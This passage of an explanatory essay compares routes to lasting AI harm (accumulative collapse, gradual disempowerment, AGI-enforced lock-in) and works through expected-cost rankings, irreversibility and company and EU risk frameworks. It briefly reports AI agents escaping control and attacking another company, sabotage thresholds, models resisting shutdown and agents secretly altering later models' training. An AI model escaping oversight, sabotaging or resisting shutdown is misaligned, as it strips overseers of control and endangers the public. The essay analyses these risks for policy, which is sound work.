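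Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of all wealth. Fake content makes public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. The trigger is a cyberattack on power grids. The table lists the steps in the chain from there and the evidence each would need.

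| Step in the scenario | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI-driven attack blacks out power grids on three continents | That one attack can disable many separately run grids for long enough to matter |
| Financial markets collapse | That central banks and trading halts would fail to contain the panic |
| Protests and riots spread | That people in a long blackout would mostly turn on each other or the authorities instead of cooperating |
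| Distrust and failing AI systems prevent governments from restoring order | That low trust delays repairs, and that hospitals and networks have no working backup |
| Countries cannot help each other, and regional conflicts become larger wars | That governments in crisis would fight rather than concentrate on problems at home |
| Civilisation collapses for good | That something would stop the survivors from rebuilding, even over centuries |

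If each of the six steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of about 1.6%. At 80% per step, it would be about 26%. The result depends heavily on the probability of each step, which nobody has measured. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk, because other chains could lead to the same outcome and a badly weakened society would make every step more likely.

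The last step has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but it does little to show that the damage would last, since the world economy had nearly returned to its old trend by 2025. A better reply is that a worldwide collapse might leave no country able to help the others. That makes permanent collapse harder to rule out, but doesn't show that it is likely.

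Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring for signs that society is close to a threshold. Such monitoring may be difficult, since standard warning signals could not even identify which beehives would collapse.

Bales offers a related account, the polycrisis model, which consists of three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. He is more specific than Kasirzadeh about why harms would interact, suggesting several ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with others:

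- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have little reason to stop it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. He also notes that harms can offset each other, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The American nuclear industry became safer after Three Mile Island in roughly this way. The model depends on whether AI's harms would mostly worsen or mostly offset each other, which is an open question.

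### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control slowly, without a disaster. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Because firms need workers, workers have money to spend, and so firms make what people want. If AI did nearly all the work, much of that money would no longer go to workers.

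Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers, officials and a general willingness to obey the law. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its people to staff its offices and army.

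The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would preserve people's spending power. Kulveit and colleagues object that this remedy would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They expect other remedies to replace one problem with another too. If the state protected people from harmful AI-made culture, for example, it would gain power over what they read and believe.

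Disempowerment can be relative, where people live well but decide less and less, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes the path to absolute disempowerment in four steps: AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. This could happen even after a period of prosperity. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion.

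There is little direct evidence for any of this yet. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, and they describe the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI alone.

### Would people let it happen?

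In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment both include too little about the social mechanisms involved. Both accounts contain feedback that makes the harm worse but almost none that would slow it, and both treat people largely as onlookers.

People would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States, so a global and permanent loss of control seems unlikely to him. He also suggests that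 fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

He does not claim to have ruled out disempowerment, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Defenders of the gradual accounts can also find several replies in work that appeared before his critique:

- Automated police and armies could predict and suppress a revolt, and would not refuse orders as human soldiers sometimes do. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument, though Jedlička thinks they pass over the conflict too quickly.
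- Competitive pressure to automate could reduce the differences between countries.
- *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes an institutional mechanism. Organisations bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive, and each time they do so, people become less able to challenge the next decision.

The last of these predicts that people will keep the vote while real power moves elsewhere. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats the vote as a safeguard, because people can use it to elect representatives who regulate AI. Elections probably are a safeguard as long as officials can understand and overrule the systems they rely on.

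Jedlička's criticism seems right about the near future, while strikes still cost employers money and governments still need taxpayers. It is weaker for a later period when neither is true. Who is right therefore depends on whether people act before they lose their bargaining power, and on how much a country would sacrifice by keeping them in charge. If the sacrifice were small, one successful country could set an example for the rest, but a large one might make that country fall behind and leave it unable to protect its arrangements.

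### A constitution that AI enforces

The third route requires only a group that gains power and wants to keep it, without any collapse or drift. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine it in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

One definition of lock-in compares what an extremely well-informed observer could predict before and after some moment. Before it, the observer is notably uncertain how an important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. After it, far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance. Human extinction meets this definition, and so would a permanent world government. This kind of lock-in could be deliberate, unlike that of a keyboard layout.

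MacAskill summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of the police and army or build every military robot to obey the same rules. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no fire or earthquake could destroy them all, and occasionally restart the original to check that its successors had not changed.

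He adds several other developments that could help a group stay in power:

- Leaders might live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies.
- They could design future people or AIs to share their values, so that no new generation questioned them.
- People could alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable.
- Once society had invented everything it could invent, new technology would no longer upset the existing order.
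- If defence became much easier than attack, whoever held a territory could keep it. This might apply above all to distant star systems, where the first settlers could stay in control permanently.

### How short-term power could become permanent

A regime would not need all of this from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, then those to secure another 40, and so on. He thinks the process could begin before the technology for permanent control exists. The framers of the American constitution, for instance, might end up shaping the far future if their ideas survive until the United States builds AGI-based institutions around them.

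The argument for permanence works only if a government's risk of falling shrinks quickly from one term to the next. Longer terms in office are not enough by themselves. Suppose a government's first term is ten years, each later term is twice as long as the last, and the chance of falling is 10% in every term. The government has about a 35% chance of completing ten terms, or 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

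For many purposes, it hardly matters whether a harmful regime lasts a century or forever. At a 2% discount rate, the century-long regime does about 86% as much damage as the permanent one. Permanence matters much more to people who discount the future very little, as MacAskill does.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so a fall means that events will have partly settled how good or bad the future will be. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. A fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer could put the odds at about 79 to 21, in favour of either outcome. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for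 it.

### Would anything last that long?

Regimes that meant to last forever have fallen, which is a strong reason to doubt that any regime could be permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot. Past rulers died, could not fully control their successors, and faced rivals and new inventions. He thinks AI could remove each of these obstacles.

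The evidence that leaders' ageing and death caused much upheaval is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Removing the known causes of upheaval might also leave unknown ones, including some that AI creates. So the historical record does not refute the argument, but it shifts the burden of proof onto those who expect the upheaval to stop.

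Copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. If each stored copy of a rule has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. But even perfect storage does not prevent an AGI's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, having less experienced copies supervise the others, and keeping them away from ideas that might change their values. They admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

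**Rivals** are harder to deal with. The claim that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. Jedlička expects countries to diverge, which counts against this assumption. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance would probably pull far ahead, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If that didn't happen, rivals could sign a treaty that AGIs enforce on both sides, which would lock in a balance of power instead of one ruler.

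**Internal splits** have brought down many governments. A government with an army of loyal machines would not face a coup from its soldiers, and it could use AI to watch each citizen. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If prices fell tenfold each decade, the yearly cost would be under $900 after 20 years. But the government's founders could disagree about what to make permanent. Central control would also create a single target for attack, and Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

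All of this assumes AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Developers cannot yet guarantee that, as OpenAI's escaped agents show. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is probably solvable for this purpose, since a dominant power could use slow and expensive methods. They argue that lasting institutions are feasible, without arguing that anyone will build them. Holden Karnofsky, who also takes lock-in seriously, calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

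### How one route can lead to another

A slow decline can make a sudden takeover easier. Bales points out that an AI would need less skill to seize power if people had already handed most decisions to machines, and that a divided society would be slower to notice and respond. Someone who doubts that AI could overthrow today's governments might reasonably worry more about a takeover after twenty years of growing dependence on AI.

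A sudden event can also create a lasting political order. MacAskill expects governments to build widespread surveillance during very rapid technological change, partly to stop people from making biological weapons. That surveillance would also help those in power to stay there. An attack that killed relatively few people could do permanent harm if frightened voters accepted controls they could never remove.

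Resistance could have the same result. Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment might continue for years until an uprising breaks out with little warning. People might regain control if it succeeded, but if the government crushed it, the defeat could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently fix the country's path.

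## Which threats should come first?

A government with one budget has to weigh outcomes that allow no recovery against gradual losses of skill or trust and accidents with temporary effects. The formulas for valuing lasting harms put all three on one scale, but most of the inputs are guesses.

### A worked ranking

The table uses invented figures to show how a ranking works. Each cost is the expected total over all future time at a 2% discount rate, as a percentage of one year's output.

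| Threat | Assumptions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5% chance each year, 4% of output lost at first, two-year half-life | 27 |
| Epistemic degradation that fades | 20% chance, 1% of output lost at first, ten-year half-life | 2 |
| Epistemic degradation that is permanent | 20% chance, 1% of output lost every year | 10 |
| Epistemic degradation that slows growth | 20% chance, 0.1 percentage points off annual growth forever | 48 |
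| Accidents with no recovery | One accident in 100 ends everything | 120 more |

The assumed accident is far larger than any AI accident so far. Its initial loss is about the same as the fall in world output per person in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Each accident costs about 11% of a year's output in total before its effects fade, and one happens every 20 years on average.

Without the last row, the growth drag comes first and accidents second, but small changes in the assumptions reverse the order. If the drag stopped after ten years and the lost output never came back, its expected cost would fall from 48 to 9. If a tenth of each accident's loss never faded, the expected cost of accidents would rise from 27 to about 75. At a 5% discount rate, accidents cost 10 and the drag costs 8. If one accident in 600 ended everything, accidents would cost as much as the drag.

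Doubling the initial loss from an accident would also put accidents first, but past disasters give analysts some idea of how large that loss could be. The order depends mostly on the two inputs analysts know least about, and past disasters are much less help in estimating these. One is whether AI's effects on judgement would fade, which determines whether the loss from epistemic degradation is 2 or 48. The other is how often an AI accident would allow no recovery.

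The largest threat is also not always the best one to work on. Halving the chance of accidents would save about 14. Reducing the chance of the growth drag from 20% to 18% would save about 5. If both programmes cost the same, the money should go to preventing accidents, even though the drag is the larger threat in this example.

### Reasons to put slow harms first

People who reason badly or distrust each other will probably handle every other danger worse. Suppose epistemic degradation raises the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 6% and lengthens the half-life of the damage from two years to three. The expected damage from accidents then rises from 27 to 48. Degradation has a 20% chance of happening, so this adds about 4 to its expected damage, or about 9 if one accident in 100 ends everything. Counting this effect can roughly double the expected damage from permanent degradation, but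 it justifies putting slow harms first only if they weaken the response to accidents much more than this.

Slow harms also lack a sudden event that draws attention to them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of skill or trust is more like the social media case. Accidents will attract money and attention even if no one ranks them highly, which is a reason to reserve some of both for slow harms.

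Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, slow harms such as rising inequality and the erosion of trust will matter far more than catastrophes. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They mainly blame companies and other organisations that use AI to pursue their ordinary interests, whereas attackers play a large part in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

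*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, reaches a similar view from a more worried starting point. Its guess is that if advanced AI turns out very badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess" of many causes with no single event to blame. This is not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

### Reasons to put accidents first

Investigators can usually find out what caused an accident, and many of the remedies have been in use for decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes how, when malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and released fixes faster. Nobody has a comparable record of restoring a society's judgement. It is also unclear how much judgement would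 need restoring, since most of the measured effects of AI on opinions have faded and the evidence on skills is mixed.

A separate reason to put accidents first is that a country might never recover from one. A country that neglects a slow harm for ten years can often still change course, although the repair will cost more.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI that misread its instructions dangerously would fail in minor tasks, and that its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it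 with important decisions.

The Hugging Face break-in counts against the last part of this argument. OpenAI shut down the model that did most of the damage, but only after agents had attacked another company, even though there had been earlier warning signs.

The risk also belongs in the ranking even if we are unsure whether it is real. If the chance is only one in five that accidents can end everything at the rate in the table, the expected loss from accidents is still about 51, slightly more than the loss from the growth drag.

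### Preparing for both

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid much of this argument by investing in resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government and funding research on AI's risks
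- direct defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, through open models and competition, so that defenders have it too

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth could backfire, because it would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

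In the worked ranking, resilience does well against harms that people can recover from. Halving the recovery time after accidents saves about 13. Turning a permanent 1% loss into one with a ten-year half-life saves about 8. A programme that did both would save about 21, and a government could adopt it without knowing which threat was larger. Faster recovery would not help after an accident that nobody survived. A society has to prevent such an accident or stop it from spreading, and some of the direct defences might help with that.

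Narayanan and Kapoor would object to ranking the threats at all. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophes have no such records or rules, so estimates of their probability often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a good reason not to treat 27 or 48 as a finding. But an official who divides a budget between two threats is judging their relative importance anyway, and writing down the numbers shows which assumption that judgement depends on.

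A reply published in 2026, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary technology. It also suggests that the original paper's policies may still be right, because defences must keep up with attackers. This agreement is encouraging because a measure both sides support is less likely to be a mistake if one side is wrong.

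Governments have still done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that this takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies are poorly defended, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

### The value of waiting

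A decision that nobody can undo has a hidden disadvantage, because people lose the chance to act on what they learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and it is known as the irreversibility effect.

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to stop teaching doctors to read scans without AI. Stopping now saves £10 million in the first period. There is an even chance that the AI is reliable, and everyone will know by the second period. If it is reliable, going without the training saves another £40 million. If it isn't, the lack of trained doctors costs £30 million, and the teachers will have left.

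| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = £15 million |
| Decide now to stop in the second period | ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = £5 million |
| Wait, then stop only if the AI is reliable | ½ × 40 = £20 million |

Waiting is better than stopping now because it avoids the £30 million loss. The option value of keeping the training going is £15 million, the difference between the last two rows, which is more than the £10 million saved by stopping immediately. An analyst who forgot that the service would learn something would compare only the first two rows and stop now.

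The result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the service could rebuild the training for £5 million and avoid the loss, stopping now would be worth £27.5 million. If nobody knew more about the AI in the second period, waiting would be worth only £5 million.

*Radical Optionality* makes the related argument that governments should prepare for a broad range of AI outcomes instead of betting on one. It assumes that there is a real possibility AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that what such AI could do is deeply uncertain.

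Precautions can be irreversible too. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings and executive action later undid US restrictions on exporting encryption software, but they link the terrorist attacks that followed the invention of dynamite to a lasting expansion of government surveillance. Delay also causes permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a better medicine would have saved. The irreversibility effect therefore supports measures that sacrifice little to preserve a choice, such as continuing to train some people without AI, more strongly than it supports halting AI altogether.

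### Several catastrophes at once

The worked ranking treats each threat separately and adds up the costs. This works for small losses, but Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can fail for very large ones.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at some future date, and each will halve whatever people can then consume. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one of them. Preventing each costs 35%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore recommend preventing both, but people do best by preventing exactly one:

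| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

After paying to prevent one catastrophe, people are poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the second catastrophe also matters less once they no longer face the first. They would now give up only 33% to prevent it, less than the 35% that prevention costs.

Other dangers in the background have the opposite effect. People would give up 40% to prevent one of the two catastrophes, but only 33% if the other didn't exist. A society that may be poor for other reasons needs whatever it can save more. Martin and Pindyck note that this effect requires fairly strong risk aversion.

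Starting with the worst danger and working down the list can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes. If people can prevent only one, the first is the best choice. Preventing all three is better still, but preventing only the second and third is best. When Martin and Pindyck applied a fuller model to seven real threats, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism, the best set to prevent depended on people's risk aversion and patience, as Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains.

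The usual rule is still good enough for most AI policies. Martin and Pindyck say it holds when projects are few and small compared with the economy, and testing AI agents more carefully or teaching some classes without chatbots would cost far less than 1% of output. Their warning applies to proposals such as a long worldwide halt to AI, which could cost enough to change what people can afford to do about pandemics or climate change.

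They also allow for measures that reduce two dangers at once, as when action against nuclear terrorism helps prevent bioterrorism. An analyst should credit a measure with everything it prevents. A measure against one threat may also worsen another. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few trusted users could prevent some attacks, but *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* warns that it could also concentrate power.

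### How soon AI changes everything

Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027 or 2028, while others expect this around 2040. The date affects the ranking of threats because accidents and slow harms build up differently. Doubling the time doubles the number of accidents, but it roughly quadruples the damage from a drag on growth, at least in the early decades, because each year output falls further below what it would have been.

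The next table counts only accidents and erosion that happen before AI reaches that level. It uses the assumptions of the worked ranking and leaves out accidents that end everything. The growth drag has two columns because its effects might disappear when AI takes over the work, or the lost output might never come back.

| Time until AI matches the best researchers | Accidents | Growth drag, if its effects then disappear | Growth drag, if the lost output never returns |
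|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 14 years | 6.7 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Never | 27 | 48 | 48 |

If AI's arrival makes the lost skills irrelevant, accidents come first on either date, because the drag from erosion would need about 70 years to overtake them. If the damage carries over, the drag comes first on either date. An early date reduces the harm from erosion in both cases, but it doesn't change which threat comes first.

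Once AI is doing the research, damage to people's research skills might no longer matter, but damage to trust or democratic institutions probably would. It would matter most in the years when people were deciding how to use the new AI, because even a brief loss of judgement in that period could do permanent harm.

The date also affects which remedies are worth starting. OpenAI can tighten its controls within weeks. If a school reform begins in 2027, few of its students will be adults by 2028, but it could have changed a whole generation by 2040. If AI matches top researchers in two years, the chance of an irreversible accident may rise soon, which is another reason to work on containment now.

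### What rules and companies weigh

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats irreversibility and chain reactions as secondary traits of a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the code, lists three "essential" characteristics. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Irreversibility is a "contributing" characteristic, and the code gives no method for weighing it.

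Every developer that signs must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means deliberately distorting beliefs or behaviour, so it would not cover a doctor's loss of skill from using a helpful tool. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public mental health and democratic processes, and could choose to add loss of skill. But if older and weaker models also cause that loss, it would not have the first essential characteristic.

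Irreversibility has a clearer effect on deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, developers have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Two days may be long enough to confirm that a power station has burned down, but not to find out whether customers will come back. Under the code, an incident also counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to deal with the risk, so a case can be closed while the harm continues.

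Companies' own frameworks mostly concern sudden disasters:

- OpenAI requires a risk on its most closely tracked list to be measurable as well as instantaneous or irremediable. It moved AI self-improvement onto the list partly because the harm might be impossible to remedy. The list has consequences, since OpenAI strengthened its protections when GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports.
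- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". A loss of $1,000 for each of ten million people would be ten times as large, but it might involve no single incident. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.
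- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could in principle be slow. One of its thresholds concerns AI whose sabotage could permanently make a later worldwide disaster much more likely. An act like that might do no visible harm at the time. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed.
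- Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025. It defined this as the misuse of AI to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category remains in the April 2026 version, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes. How long the changed beliefs last is not part of the definition.

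Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to treating a lasting change in risk as a harm in its own right. Neither the EU code nor any of these definitions requires an estimate of how many years a harm would last. Companies may reasonably leave slow harms to governments, which can see effects across many products, but governments would then have to measure those harms.

### A short procedure

An analyst could compare AI threats in seven steps:

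1. Describe each harm as a loss that begins at a certain size and then fades, stays, recurs or grows. Measure it against what would have happened without AI.
2. Give a probability to each of three cases: the harm fades within a year or two, it fades over decades, or it never fades.
3. Estimate the chance of an outcome with no recovery separately, and show the ranking with and without it.
4. Repeat the sums at discount rates of 1% and 5%, and with early and late dates for AI that matches the best researchers.
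5. Find the input that changes the order most easily, such as whether lost skills return, and pay for research on it.
6. Compare remedies by how much harm each prevents for its cost, across all the threats it affects.
7. Before any step that nobody can undo, ask what people would learn by waiting and what the delay would cost.

Deaths, lost freedom and other harms that output does not measure need their own rows. The analyst should also decide in advance what would change the ranking, because otherwise it is easy to explain away bad news. These events should prompt a revision:

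- Two accidents as large as the one in the worked ranking happen within five years. At a 5% yearly chance, this has a probability of only about 3%, so the assumed rate would probably be too low.
- A victim of a major AI accident has recovered less than half of the loss after two years.
- People who stop using AI still perform worse a year later, or the loss keeps growing among those who have used it longest.
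- Several good studies find that skills return within months, which would move slow harms down.
- Investigators find that AI agents have secretly altered the training or testing of later models.
- AI begins to do the work of the best human researchers, or the forecast date for this moves by several years.
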